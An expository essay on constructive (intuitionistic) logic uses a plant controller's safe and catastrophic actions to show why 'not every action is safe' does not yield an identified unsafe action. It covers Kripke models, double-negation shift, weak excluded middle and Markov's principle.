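# From "not every action is safe" to an unsafe action: where constructive logic blocks the step

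## What "there is" and "not" mean in constructive logic

Mathematicians use intuitionistic logic when a claim that something exists has to be backed by an example. It grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who argued from 1907 onwards that mathematical objects are mental constructions. His student Arend Heyting formalized it in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* describes it as classical logic without the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any statement A, either A or not A. Other schools of constructive mathematics accept the same principles, so people often call it constructive logic.

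Classical and constructive logic agree on many arguments, but they disagree about the seemingly trivial step from "not every action is safe" to "some action is unsafe".

Suppose the controller of a chemical plant can take only the actions on a certain list, which may be infinite. The engineers have proved that a run of only safe actions cannot burst the main valve. Last night the valve burst, and the log of the run is gone. So not every action on the list is safe, but this argument contains no example of an unsafe one. A classical logician still concludes that some action is unsafe. An intuitionist concludes only that not every action is safe, because of what "some" and "not" mean in intuitionistic logic.

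The basic notion is C(x), which means "action x is catastrophic". S(x), "action x is safe", is short for "not C(x)".

### The proof interpretation

Classical logic explains "and", "or" and the rest by saying when a compound statement is true. Intuitionists explain them by saying what counts as a proof. The explanation bears the names of Brouwer, Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who in 1932 treated propositions as problems and proofs as their solutions. These are its clauses as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* gives them, with actions for examples:

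- A proof of "A and B" is a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B. To prove that venting and flushing are both catastrophic, prove it of venting and prove it of flushing.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, plus the information which one. Anyone who has proved that venting or flushing is catastrophic can name one of the two.
- A proof of "A implies B" is a method that transforms any proof of A into a proof of B.
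- Absurdity, written ⊥, has no proof. "Not A", written ¬A, is short for "A implies ⊥". A proof that venting is not catastrophic is therefore a method that would turn any proof of its being catastrophic into a contradiction.
- A proof of "every action is catastrophic", ∀x C(x), is a method that takes any action x and returns a proof of C(x).
- A proof of "some action is catastrophic", ∃x C(x), is an action together with a proof that this action is catastrophic.

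"Every" and "some" always range over a domain fixed beforehand, here the controller's list. *Commutative algebra* (2016), a book on constructive methods, lists three parts of an existence proof: the object, a proof that it belongs to the set, and a proof that it has the property. An engineer who names a catastrophic action that the controller cannot take has therefore not proved that the list contains an unsafe action.

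The philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished canonical proofs, which have exactly the form the clauses describe, from proofs that an effective method can convert into that form in a finite time. A proof that "some action is catastrophic" can be a long chain of lemmas rather than an explicit pair, as long as someone could mechanically extract an action from it.

The clause for "implies" is the most important here because "not" is a special case of it, and it also drew the most criticism. A proof of "A implies B" does not require A to have a proof. Heyting gave an example in 1937 using the decimals of π. If the sequence 0123456789 occurs there, then so does 012345678, since whoever finds the longer sequence has found the shorter one. At the time nobody knew whether the longer one occurs; a computer found it in 1997, starting at the 17,387,594,880th decimal. Heyting was answering Hans Freudenthal,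 a former assistant of Brouwer's, who objected that a hypothetical construction supplies nothing to build with. G. F. C. Griss, another mathematician close to Brouwer, went further and from 1941 wanted to remove negation from intuitionistic mathematics altogether, on the ground that nobody can have a clear intuition of something that turns out to be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to the Proof Interpretation* covers both objections. The standard reading survived them, but both men had correctly noticed that a proof of ¬A is a method for handling proofs of A, even though no proof of A can exist.

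The engineers have a method for turning any proof that all actions are safe into a contradiction. A constructive proof that "some action is catastrophic" must supply such an action, and their method need not contain one. *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) makes the general point that proving an object's non-existence impossible gives no construction that one mathematician could pass on to another. Excluded middle has a similar problem. A general proof of "A or not A" would have to give, for any A, either a proof of A or a method for refuting it, and nobody has a general way to do that.

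### Two arguments that both end in a contradiction

Intuitionists may assume a statement and derive an absurdity in order to prove its negation, though people new to constructive logic often think this is forbidden. *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (2010), a post by the mathematician Andrej Bauer on the blog Mathematics and Computation, distinguishes two rules. A proof of negation assumes A, derives absurdity and concludes ¬A. A proof by contradiction assumes ¬A, derives absurdity and concludes A. Proof of negation is valid in both constructive and classical logic because it only applies the clause for "not", while proof by contradiction is valid only in classical logic.

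Bauer's example of a proof of negation is the usual argument that √2 is not rational. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a and b have no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a is even, say a = 2c. Then 2c² = b², so b is also even, and a and b share the factor 2, contradicting the assumption. The conclusion, "√2 is not rational", is a negation. Every step is constructive, although many mathematicians would call this a proof by contradiction.

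The two rules are different, although each seems to follow from the other when ¬A replaces A. If we assume ¬A and derive absurdity, the rule for negations gives us only ¬¬A. To get from ¬¬A to A, we have to cancel the double negation, which is the principle in dispute.

A double negation can carry very little information. For example, intuitionistic logic proves ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A) for every A, where ∨ means "or". To prove it, assume ¬(A ∨ ¬A). If A held, then A ∨ ¬A would hold, which contradicts the assumption, so ¬A. But ¬A also gives A ∨ ¬A, which is a contradiction, so ¬¬(A ∨ ¬A). The same argument works whether A is about venting or an open problem in number theory, and it gives no hint whether A or ¬A holds. If double negations cancelled, the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, would follow for every A.

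The difference is easy to miss in proofs about actions. One engineer writes "Suppose every action is safe", reaches a contradiction, and concludes that not every action is safe. A colleague who wants to show that some action is catastrophic supposes that none is, rewrites this as "Suppose every action is safe", and reaches the same contradiction by the same lines. Bauer warns about pushing the negation inward before starting, because it makes the bodies of the two proofs indistinguishable. The proofs differ only in the last line, where the colleague, having shown that it cannot be the case that no action is catastrophic, cancels the two negations and concludes that some action is catastrophic without identifying one.

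### Weyl's paper treasure

Hermann Weyl, who sided with Brouwer in 1921, objected to bare existence statements. He wrote that "2 is an even number" is a real judgement because it expresses a state of affairs, while "there is an even number" is only a "judgement abstract" drawn from it. *Weyl's Quantifiers* (Toader, 2024) translates the passage in which he compares such an abstract to a paper announcing that a treasure exists without disclosing where. In Weyl's view, the abstract is worthless until someone supplies the judgement behind it. He thought slightly better of universal statements, which he took to be instructions for recovering a real judgement whenever one is given a particular number.

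The philosopher Frank Ramsey took this to mean that statements with "all" and "some" were meaningless for Weyl, and many commentators followed him. Toader argues that they misread Weyl. On Toader's reconstruction, the meaning of a paper that sends people to look for a treasure is its use in prompting that search.

Weyl and the standard interpretation agree that nobody may assert "some action is catastrophic" without having an instance, but they disagree about what else one may do with the sentence. Heyting treats it as a full proposition, which one can assume, draw consequences from, deny, or put inside a larger statement. *Weyl, Gödel and the Grundlagenstreit* collects Weyl's restrictions. Nothing follows from an existence statement, "some" may not occur within the scope of "every", and neither existence statements nor universal ones may be negated. Under these rules the engineers could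 not even state their result, "not every action is safe", because it negates a universal statement. Weyl banned such negations because he thought they would be existence statements, which he held to have no content. His argument assumes the classical step from "not all" to "some not", so he probably had classical negation in mind.

David Hilbert, the leading defender of classical mathematics against Brouwer, also saw the difficulty. He wrote in 1922 that when a property does not hold of everything in an infinite collection, we do not yet know that there is actually a thing without the property. Heyting addressed this difficulty by reinterpreting "not" as the derivability of an absurdity, which gives "not every action is safe" a definite meaning and a definite kind of proof. Weyl's reading did not prevail, but according to Martin-Löf, in *Weyl's Attempted Mediation Between Intuitionism and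 Formalism*, part of it survives in type theory, a formal system for constructive mathematics. There it explains what it is to make an existential judgement rather than what an existential proposition means.

A reader can accept all of classical logic and still use the distinction, because the distinction records what information a proof carries. *Constructive Mathematical Truth* defines a statement as constructively true if it is true and has a witness, computable by default, for any existence claim it contains. Kurt Gödel thought intuitionistic logic was richer than classical logic because it distinguishes formulas that classical logic treats as equivalent and is no less consistent.

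### Decidable and stable predicates

Intuitionists accept any particular instance of excluded middle that has a proof. C is decidable when ∀x (C(x) ∨ ¬C(x)) has a proof. By the clauses, such a proof is a method that takes any action, answers "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic", and gives a proof of the answer, so it is a test that always finishes and is always right.

If C is decidable and the list of actions is finite, then "some action is catastrophic" is also decidable, because the engineers can test every action. Brouwer accepted excluded middle for finite collections for this reason. The argument fails for an infinite list. For example, we can check whether any given number is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. It is still open, so nobody can currently assert either that such a number exists or that none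 does. If the conjecture were settled, another open problem could serve as the example.

A predicate C is stable when ¬¬C(x) implies C(x) for every x. Every decidable predicate is stable, because a test establishes either C(x) or ¬C(x) for each x. Suppose ¬¬C(x) holds. If the test gives C(x), the implication holds. If it gives ¬C(x), this contradicts ¬¬C(x), and intuitionistic logic allows any conclusion from a contradiction, including C(x). The Norwegian mathematician Ingebrigt Johansson rejected this last rule. He wrote to Heyting in 1935 that it "contradicts my intuition in the most violent way", and he built a weaker system, minimal logic, without it. The disagreement hardly matters in arithmetic, where the rule becomes a theorem if absurdity is defined as 0 = 1.

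The converse fails, because a predicate can be stable without being decidable. Brouwer showed in 1923 that three negations reduce to one, so every statement of the form ¬A is stable, whether or not anyone can decide it. To prove this, assume ¬¬¬A and suppose A. Then ¬¬A follows, which contradicts the assumption, so ¬A holds. Equality of real numbers, for example, is stable because it is the negation of apartness (one number being definitely smaller than the other), but comparing digits cannot always decide it, since two expansions that agree for a million digits may still differ later.

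If we define S(x) as ¬C(x), safety is stable whatever "catastrophic" means, but catastrophe may not be. If we instead take "safe" as the basic notion, with its own criteria, safety may not be stable either.

### Kripke models

The clauses of the proof interpretation are informal and cannot by themselves show that something is unprovable. Whether they rule out excluded middle depends on what "method" means. Suppose any function counts as a method, even an uncomputable one. If A has no proof, then the empty function "transforms" every proof of A into a contradiction, because there are none to transform, and so ¬A has a proof. Every statement is then either provable or refutable. *An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory* (2024) attributes this result to the timeless picture behind the clauses, in which a proof either exists or is impossible. The remedy it describes is to speak of proofs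 available at a given point.

Saul Kripke's models of 1965 give a similar account in terms of truth. A Kripke model consists of stages of knowledge, partially ordered in time, so that the future may branch. Each stage has a non-empty domain of objects. Later stages may add objects but never remove any, and basic facts stay established once they have been established. "k forces A" means that A is established at stage k. In the rules below, "from k on" includes k itself.

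- k forces "A and B" if it forces both, and "A or B" if it forces at least one of them.
- k forces "A implies B" if every stage from k on that forces A also forces B.
- k forces ¬A if no stage from k on forces A.
- k forces ∀x A(x) if every stage from k on forces A(d) for each object d that exists at that stage.
- k forces ∃x A(x) if it forces A(d) for some object d that exists at k already.

To deny something, then, is to make a claim about the whole future, while "some" has to be made good on the spot.

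The smallest interesting example has one action, venting, and two stages, Monday and Tuesday. Somebody has established that venting is catastrophic by Tuesday, but nobody has on Monday, so Monday does not force C(venting). Monday does not force ¬C(venting) either, because Tuesday comes later and forces C(venting). "C(venting) or not C(venting)" therefore fails on Monday. Monday does force ¬¬C(venting), since neither day forces ¬C(venting), so C is not even stable in this model. If we add an alternative Tuesday on which nobody has established that venting is catastrophic and nobody ever will, Monday forces neither ¬C(venting) nor ¬¬C(venting).

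Kripke proved that a sentence is a theorem of intuitionistic logic exactly when every stage of every such model forces it. A single Monday on which excluded middle and the cancelling of double negations fail is therefore enough to show that logic alone doesn't prove either. It doesn't show that venting is undecidable in any actual plant, where the engineers may have a good test. If venting is the only action on the list, the original two-day model also blocks the classical step from "not every action is safe" to "some action is catastrophic".

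## Which half of the duality holds and which half fails

Classical logic has two laws for moving a negation past a quantifier:

- ¬∃x C(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬C(x). "No action is catastrophic" amounts to "every action is non-catastrophic".
- ¬∀x S(x) is equivalent to ∃x ¬S(x). "Not every action is safe" amounts to "some action is unsafe".

The textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics* calls classical negation a duality because it exchanges "every" with "some" and "and" with "or". The two equivalences for "every" and "some" consist of four implications. Intuitionistic logic proves all of them except the one from "not every action is safe" to "some action is unsafe".

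From here on, "safe" is a basic predicate with its own criteria, such as passing an inspection, and "unsafe" means ¬S(x). The definition of S(x) as ¬C(x) comes up again at the end because it changes what one can prove.

### Three implications with constructive proofs

The proofs use the usual rules for quantifiers, which the textbook for the proof checker Lean also explains. To prove that every action has a property, we prove it for an arbitrary action. The property then follows for any particular action. To use the claim that some action has a property, we call such an action a and derive a conclusion that does not mention a.

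From ¬∃x C(x) to ∀x ¬C(x):

1. Assume ¬∃x C(x).
2. Take an arbitrary action a and assume C(a).
3. Then ∃x C(x), with a as the example.
4. Line 3 contradicts line 1.
5. So ¬C(a). This is a proof of negation, and it drops the assumption C(a).
6. Since a was arbitrary, ∀x ¬C(x).

From ∀x ¬C(x) to ¬∃x C(x):

1. Assume ∀x ¬C(x).
2. Assume ∃x C(x), and call such an action a, so that C(a).
3. By line 1, ¬C(a).
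4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other.
5. So ¬∃x C(x), dropping the assumption in line 2.

From ∃x ¬S(x) to ¬∀x S(x):

1. Assume ∃x ¬S(x), and call such an action a, so that ¬S(a).
2. Assume ∀x S(x).
3. By line 2, S(a).
4. Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other.
5. So ¬∀x S(x), dropping the assumption in line 2.

The first two proofs are almost trivial under the proof interpretation. A proof of ¬∃x C(x) is a method that takes a pair, an action and a proof that the action is catastrophic, and returns a contradiction. A proof of ∀x ¬C(x) is a method that takes the action first and then the proof, and returns a contradiction. Programmers routinely convert between these two kinds of function. None of the three proofs uses the rule that a contradiction implies everything, so they also hold in Johansson's minimal logic.

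An engineer who has shown that no action on the list is catastrophic can therefore conclude, without classical assumptions, that each action is not catastrophic.

### Where the fourth proof stops

The remaining implication starts from ¬∀x S(x) and has to reach ∃x ¬S(x). A direct proof would have to supply an unsafe action, and the assumption need not contain one, as the burst valve showed. (Some logics have a stronger negation, for which refuting "every" does produce an instance.)

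An indirect proof gets further:

1. Assume ¬∀x S(x).
2. Assume ¬∃x ¬S(x).
3. Then ∀x ¬¬S(x), by the first proof above with ¬S in place of C.
4. **Then ¬¬∀x S(x).**
5. Line 4 contradicts line 1.
6. So ¬¬∃x ¬S(x), dropping the assumption in line 2.
7. **So ∃x ¬S(x).**

Intuitionistic logic justifies every line except the two in bold. Line 4 moves a double negation from inside "every" to outside it. Logicians call this principle double-negation shift, or the Kuroda principle:

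∀x ¬¬S(x) → ¬¬∀x S(x)

Line 7 removes a double negation in front of "some". We call the missing justification for line 4 the shift gap and the one for line 7 the witness gap.

If S is stable, line 3 gives ∀x S(x). This contradicts line 1, so the argument needs neither the shift nor line 4.

A cleverer proof could not avoid either gap. For a given S, the inference from ¬∀x S(x) to ¬¬∃x ¬S(x) is equivalent to double-negation shift. By the valid law, ¬∃x ¬S(x) is equivalent to ∀x ¬¬S(x), so ¬¬∃x ¬S(x) is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬¬S(x). The inference and double-negation shift therefore both amount to the claim that ¬∀x S(x) and ∀x ¬¬S(x) contradict each other. The classical step from ¬∀x S(x) to ∃x ¬S(x) also implies the inference across the witness gap, from ¬¬∃x ¬S(x) to ∃x ¬S(x). Suppose ¬¬∃x ¬S(x). If every action were safe, no action could be unsafe, which contradicts the supposition. So ¬∀x S(x),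 and the classical step gives ∃x ¬S(x). The classical step for S is therefore equivalent to the two bold inferences together.

A 2018 thread in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* shows the same division in Lean's mathematical library. The version of the theorem in the classical part of the library has no side conditions. The general version requires a decision procedure for S(x) at each x and another for ∃x ¬S(x). The first procedure makes S stable, which closes the shift gap, and the second makes ∃x ¬S(x) stable, which closes the witness gap.

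A classical mathematician accepts line 7 because of what "some" means classically. Stephen Kleene explained this in 1952, in a passage that the encyclopedia article *Law of excluded middle* quotes. Classically, "there is an n" means that such an n occurs somewhere in the completed infinite totality of numbers. If assuming that no such n occurs leads to a contradiction, then one must occur. An intuitionist does not think of the numbers as a completed totality, so cannot read "there is an n" this way.

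### Two actions and two possible Tuesdays

Kripke models show that both gaps are real. We need at least two actions to show this, so the one-action model of Monday and Tuesday is too small. If venting is the only action, ¬∀x S(x) and ∃x ¬S(x) both mean that venting is not safe, and the step between them is trivial. Kripke models can add new actions at later stages, but both models below keep the list of actions fixed, so neither gap depends on a changing list.

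Suppose the controller can only vent or flush. Venting is safe if the left drain pipe is clear, and flushing is safe if the right one is. The maintenance records prove that the pipes are not both clear, and they contain nothing else about the pipes. On Tuesday somebody will open the pipes and look. The model has three stages: Monday, a possible Tuesday on which venting proves safe and flushing never will, and another possible Tuesday on which flushing proves safe and venting never will.

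- Monday forces ¬∀x S(x), because no stage from Monday on forces that both actions are safe.
- Monday does not force ¬S(venting), because on one of the Tuesdays venting proves safe.
- Monday does not force ¬S(flushing), because on the other Tuesday flushing proves safe.

So Monday forces "not every action is safe" without forcing "some action is unsafe".

The shift gap is closed in this model. One Tuesday forces that flushing is unsafe and the other forces that venting is unsafe, so both force ∃x ¬S(x), and Monday therefore forces ¬¬∃x ¬S(x). Only the witness gap remains, and assuming that S is stable does not close it either, because S is already stable here. Monday does not force ¬¬S(x) for either action, and on each Tuesday the action that satisfies ¬¬S(x) also satisfies S(x).

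With two actions, "every" is just "and" and "some" is just "or". The missing step becomes one of De Morgan's laws:

¬(A ∧ B) → ¬A ∨ ¬B

where A says that venting is safe and B says that flushing is. Bakke (2025), in *De Morgan's law*, gives a machine-checked treatment of the two De Morgan equivalences. Of the four implications in them, this is again the only one without a constructive proof. If it had one, a proof that A and B are not both true would reveal which of them is false.

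Bakke also proves constructively that ¬(A ∧ B) implies ¬¬(¬A ∨ ¬B). Assume ¬(A ∧ B) and ¬(¬A ∨ ¬B), and suppose A. A proof of B would then give A ∧ B, so we have ¬B. This gives ¬A ∨ ¬B, which contradicts the second assumption, so we have ¬A. But ¬A also gives ¬A ∨ ¬B, which contradicts the second assumption again and proves ¬¬(¬A ∨ ¬B). There is therefore no shift gap for any two actions, in any model. The argument extends to longer lists, and nLab's *double-negation shift* states that the principle is constructively provable over every finite domain.

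### Weak excluded middle

How much classical logic would the two-action step need? Less than the law of excluded middle. nLab's *weak excluded middle* proves that De Morgan's law, taken for all A and B, is equivalent to the principle

¬A ∨ ¬¬A

for all A. To get this from De Morgan's law, let B be ¬A. Nothing is both true and false, so ¬(A ∧ ¬A) always holds, and De Morgan's law turns it into ¬A ∨ ¬¬A.

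For the other direction, assume ¬(A ∧ B). Applying weak excluded middle to both A and B gives four cases. In three of them, ¬A or ¬B holds, as required. In the fourth, ¬¬A and ¬¬B both hold. These imply ¬¬(A ∧ B), which contradicts ¬(A ∧ B), so the fourth case cannot arise.

Weak excluded middle fails in the plant example on Monday. Monday does not force ¬S(venting), because venting may later prove safe, and it does not force ¬¬S(venting), because venting may instead prove permanently unsafe.

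Finding an unsafe action on a finite list therefore requires less than a full safety test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a statement A testable if ¬A ∨ ¬¬A has a proof. Suppose the engineers can establish, for each action x on the list, either that it is unsafe, ¬S(x), or that nobody can prove it unsafe, ¬¬S(x). If they go through the list and find no unsafe action, then ¬¬S(x) holds for every x, and since the list is finite, ¬¬∀x S(x) follows. This contradicts ¬∀x S(x), so they must find an unsafe action, and they can name it. If S is stable, this requirement is no weaker than a full safety test, because a statement that is both testable and stable is decidable.

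The example of the two Tuesdays depends on Kripke's strict rule for "some", which requires an example already on Monday, even though everybody knows then that a specific unsafe action will turn up within a day. Evert Beth's models, which are older than Kripke's, use a weaker rule. Under Beth's rule, a stage forces ∃x A(x) if every branch through that stage eventually reaches a stage with an example. In a Beth model with these three stages, Monday would force "some action is unsafe".

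But the step fails again if, on each day, the inspection may either take place, with one of the two results, or be postponed until the next day. In one possible future, the inspection is postponed forever. On that branch nobody ever establishes that venting is unsafe or that flushing is, so Monday does not force ∃x ¬S(x) even under Beth's rule, though it still forces ¬∀x S(x). The same sentences are valid in both kinds of model, namely the theorems of intuitionistic logic, so a failure in one had to have a counterpart in the other. The Beth version also shows that the step is invalid even for someone willing to wait for the example, as long as there is no guarantee that the wait will end.

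### An endless chain of certificates

The shift gap needs an infinite list of actions. In this example, the actions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, all of them are on the list from the beginning, and "safe" means "certified by the inspectors". There is one stage for each natural number, and the stages follow one another without branching. The inspectors certify action n at stage n + 1, so no action has a certificate at stage 0, and only actions 0 to 99 have one at stage 100.

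- Take any action n. At stage n + 1 it has its certificate. No stage forces ¬S(n), because a later stage will always force S(n). So every stage forces ¬¬S(n), and this goes for every n. Every stage forces ∀x ¬¬S(x).
- Take any stage k. Action k has no certificate yet, so stage k does not force ∀x S(x). Since no stage forces it, every stage forces ¬∀x S(x).

Double-negation shift fails at every stage, because each action is "not not safe" but the model refutes "all actions are safe". *The Drinker Paradox and its Dual* (Warren, Diener and McKubre-Jordens, 2018) refutes double-negation shift with the same kind of chain, with the numbering shifted by one.

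In the two-action plant, Monday lacks a witness but still forces ¬¬∃x ¬S(x). In the chain, no stage forces ¬S(n) for any n, so every stage forces ¬∃x ¬S(x). It is therefore consistent with intuitionistic logic to assert both "not every action is safe" and "no action is unsafe".

In this model, no action ever fails its inspection. "Not every action is safe" holds only because the inspectors will never have certified every action. An intuitionistic refutation of a universal statement can come from a bad instance or from the fact that establishing all the instances is an endless task. Before taking "not every action is safe" as a warning about danger, a reader should find out whether "safe" is a predicate that inspectors establish one action at a time.

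The counterexample needs both an infinite list of actions and infinitely many stages. With a finite list, the inspectors would eventually certify the last action. With finitely many stages, double-negation shift holds however long the list is. Suppose some stage forces ∀x ¬¬S(x). Any path from it can be continued to a last stage. Nothing comes after that stage, so ¬¬S(x) and S(x) are equivalent there, and it forces ∀x S(x). Hence no stage on the way can have forced ¬∀x S(x). According to nLab, which treats a more general class of models, double-negation shift holds exactly when a last stage can be reached from every stage.

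The two models also show that each gap can be open while the other is closed. The two-action plant has only three stages, so double-negation shift holds in it for every predicate, but the witness gap stays open. The chain closes the witness gap for every predicate but leaves the shift gap open. If a stage in the chain forces ¬¬∃x ¬S(x) for some predicate S, then a later stage forces ¬S(d) for some action d. The chain does not branch, so no stage can force S(d), and the earlier stage already forces ¬S(d).

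### What double-negation shift would add

In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that a formula without quantifiers is a classical theorem exactly when its double negation is an intuitionistic theorem. The step from "not both safe" to "one of them is unsafe" is an example: intuitionistic logic does not prove it, but does prove that it is not false. With quantifiers this breaks down. The double negation of

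¬∀x S(x) → ∃x ¬S(x)

is equivalent to the implication from ¬∀x S(x) to ¬¬∃x ¬S(x), which is the shift gap again, and the chain of certificates refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding double-negation shift to intuitionistic logic restores Glivenko's theorem for all formulas.

nLab gives another description of the principle. Over arbitrary domains, double-negation shift is equivalent to the double negation of the law of excluded middle, ¬¬∀Q (Q ∨ ¬Q), where Q ranges over all propositions. One direction applies the shift to the fact that each single instance Q ∨ ¬Q is "not not" true. For the other, recall that anyone who is proving a negation and has a proof of ¬¬B may assume B. Double-negation shift concludes with a negation, so we may assume excluded middle while proving it, and with excluded middle it is trivial.

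A logic can prove a version of double-negation shift and still provide examples. In *Delimited control operators prove Double-negation Shift*, Ilik (2012) extended minimal logic with two operators from programming-language theory. One marks a place in a program, and the other captures everything the program still has to do up to that mark, so that the program can use this remainder as a function. The extended logic proves a version of double-negation shift with a fixed simple formula in place of absurdity. It also keeps the existence property, meaning that whenever it proves "some x has property P" without assumptions, it proves P of a specific object.

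The program behind the proof derives a contradiction from two inputs, a proof that each action is "not not" safe and a refutation of "every action is safe". The refutation needs a proof that every action is safe, so the program gives it a placeholder. When the refutation applies the placeholder to an action x, it needs a proof of S(x) to continue. The operator then captures the rest of the computation, which would turn a proof of S(x) into a contradiction and is therefore a refutation of S(x). The program passes this refutation to the proof of ¬¬S(x), which returns a contradiction without anyone having to prove that x is safe.

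So a logic can include double-negation shift and still provide an example for every existence claim it proves. An example is missing only when someone removes the double negation in front of "some".

### The weakest link

Both gaps close together in a common situation. Suppose the controller's only decision is how far to open a valve, and the engineers have proved that if opening it fully is safe, then so is every smaller opening. If they also know that not every opening is safe, they can conclude that opening the valve fully is unsafe, because if it were safe, every opening would be safe.

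The proof uses one statement:

∃y (S(y) → ∀x S(x))

There is an action such that, if it is safe, every action is safe. Raymond Smullyan popularized this principle as the drinker paradox, which says that in every non-empty tavern there is someone such that, if that person is drinking, everyone is. Classical logic proves it for any property. If everyone is drinking, the person can be anyone, and otherwise it can be anyone who isn't drinking. Intuitionistic logic does not prove it, so the engineers had to establish it from what they know about valves.

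Warren and colleagues worked out which Kripke models satisfy the drinker principle for every property they can express, when the only restriction on predicates is that facts stay established. If the list has more than one action, the stages must form a line without branches and the list must stay fixed. If the list is infinite, every set of stages must also contain a latest one. The example with two possible Tuesdays fails because its stages branch. The chain of certificates fails because its list is infinite and it has no latest stage.

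A sequence of candidates is easier to obtain than a single weakest link. *Blurred Drinker Paradoxes and Blurred Choice Axioms* (2026) studies "blurred" versions of the principle, in which a countable family of objects replaces the single y. A blurred version alone does not produce an unsafe action, because one still has to search the family. But the paper shows that the blurred principle and Markov's principle, which allows certain open-ended searches through the natural numbers, are together equivalent to the full law of excluded middle.

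### Whether "safe" or "catastrophic" comes first

People often write the disputed step with "catastrophic" as the basic notion:

¬∀x ¬C(x) → ∃x C(x)

If it has to hold for every predicate C, it is much stronger than the version with S, because it then implies all of classical logic, even though the two versions seem to differ only in notation.

Let A be any statement, and let C(x) mean A, whatever x is. For example, A could be "the main valve has a crack that will burst it today", so that every action is followed by a burst. As long as the list contains at least one action, ∀x ¬C(x) is equivalent to ¬A, and ∃x C(x) to A. The schema then becomes ¬¬A → A. Since A can be any statement, double negation elimination holds in general, and excluded middle follows.

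In this example, the engineers can pick any action on the list, but they lack a proof that the valve is cracked. The step to ∃x C(x) can therefore fail even though everybody agrees which action to pick.

The same substitution gives only a trivial result in the version where S is the basic predicate. If S(x) means A for every x, then ¬∀x S(x) → ∃x ¬S(x) becomes ¬A → ¬A. Warren and colleagues treat this version as a separate schema, abbreviated GMP.

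It really is weaker than excluded middle, and the model with one Monday and one Tuesday proves it, with any fixed list of actions. Suppose one of the days forces "not every action is safe". Then Tuesday does not force "every action is safe", so there is some action d that is not established as safe on Tuesday. Facts stay established, so d was not established as safe on Monday either, and both days force ¬S(d). The schema therefore holds in the model for every S. Excluded middle fails there, since on Monday it is open whether venting is catastrophic. (The sentence about d reasons classically about the model, and makes the very step that the model is about. Kripke's completeness proof also needs some classical reasoning.)

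If we again define "safe" as "not catastrophic", S is stable, so the shift gap closes. By the valid law, ¬∀x ¬C(x) is equivalent to ¬¬∃x C(x). The chain of certificates can no longer be a counterexample, because its notion of safety is not the negation of anything.

But the conclusion also changes its meaning. "Some action is unsafe" is now ∃x ¬¬C(x), which says that some action is "not not catastrophic". Three claims that a classical logician would treat as one come apart, and each implies the next:

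- ∃x C(x): there is a specific action with a proof that it is catastrophic.
- ∃x ¬¬C(x): there is a specific action with a proof that nobody can show it to be harmless.
- ¬¬∃x C(x): it is impossible that no action is catastrophic. This need not come with any action.

None of these implications can be reversed constructively. On the original Monday, with venting as the only action, ¬¬C(venting) holds but C(venting) does not, so the second claim is true without the first. In the example of the two drain pipes, the third claim is true without the second if each action is catastrophic on the Tuesday when its pipe turns out to be blocked. One Tuesday forces C(flushing) and the other forces C(venting), so Monday forces ¬¬∃x C(x). Monday does not force ¬¬C(x) for either action, because each is harmless on one of the Tuesdays.

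If "safe" means "not catastrophic", the engineers who proved that a run of safe actions could not have burst the valve have the third claim, ¬∀x ¬C(x). A test for whether a given action is catastrophic would make C stable, meaning that any action that is "not not catastrophic" is catastrophic, and so would merge the first two claims. The test alone would not take the engineers from the third claim to the first, ∃x C(x). A general theorem in the Lean community's library makes that step, and its only side condition is a decision procedure for the whole statement ∃x C(x). For a finite list of actions, a test for single actions provides that procedure. For an infinite list, the engineers can start testing and know that the search cannot fail forever, but they have no bound on how long it will take.

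## Markov's principle: searching for an action that must be there

Markov's principle is the assumption that an open-ended search succeeds if it cannot fail forever. Number the actions on an infinite list a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, and suppose that C is decidable, so that the engineers have a harm test that always ends with the right answer. "Safe" now means "not catastrophic". The principle is then

¬∀n ¬C(aₙ) → ∃n C(aₙ)

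By Markov's principle, if the actions cannot all be safe, one of them is catastrophic. The premise is equivalent to ¬¬∃n C(aₙ), so the principle supplies the missing witness when a test can detect the harm and someone can list the actions.

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Markov, son of the Markov of Markov chains, introduced the principle in lectures in 1952 and 1953. He called it the Leningrad principle, after the city where he then worked (van Atten, 2018, *The Creating Subject, the Brouwer-Kripke Schema, and infinite proofs*).

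### Testing the actions in order

*On Natural Deduction for Herbrand Constructive Logics II* (Aschieri and Manighetti, 2016) describes the procedure Markov used to justify the principle. In this case, the engineers test a₀ and stop if it is catastrophic. Otherwise they test a₁, then a₂, and so on. Since the actions cannot all pass, the search will eventually reach one that fails, and the engineers will recognise it because the test result proves C(aₙ). The search can reach any action on the list, because each has only finitely many before it and every test ends.

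The engineers know that the search cannot run forever. For an intuitionist, to say that it eventually stops is to claim more: that there is a number of tests after which it stops. The engineers have no such number, and their guarantee is only a double negation. *The Independence of Markov's Principle in Type Theory* (Coquand and Mannaa, 2016) states the principle in these terms: if it is impossible that an algorithm does not terminate, then it terminates. Markov's argument therefore justifies the principle by applying that same principle to the search program.

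The same circularity appears in formal work. *Syntactic Effectful Realizability in Higher-Order Logic* (2025) adds a linear-search operation to a system that interprets proofs as programs. This operation can serve as the program for Markov's principle if, for instance, one assumes the principle in the mathematics used to check the program.

Defenders of Markov's principle reply that it is harmless. In *Markov's Principle, Markov's Rule and the Notion of Constructive Proof*, Moschovakis reports two results about adding it to Heyting arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers with intuitionistic logic. If the enlarged theory proves that some number passes a given mechanical test, it also proves that a specific number passes. And if it proves that an algorithm halts on every input, Heyting arithmetic already proves this without the principle.

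Moschovakis counts these results as an argument that the arithmetical versions of the principle are constructively true, though they directly show only that the principle is safe to use. *Brouwer and Euclid* (2017) explains Brouwer's resistance by this difference, since he wanted a principle to be true, not just convenient and apparently harmless, before he accepted it.

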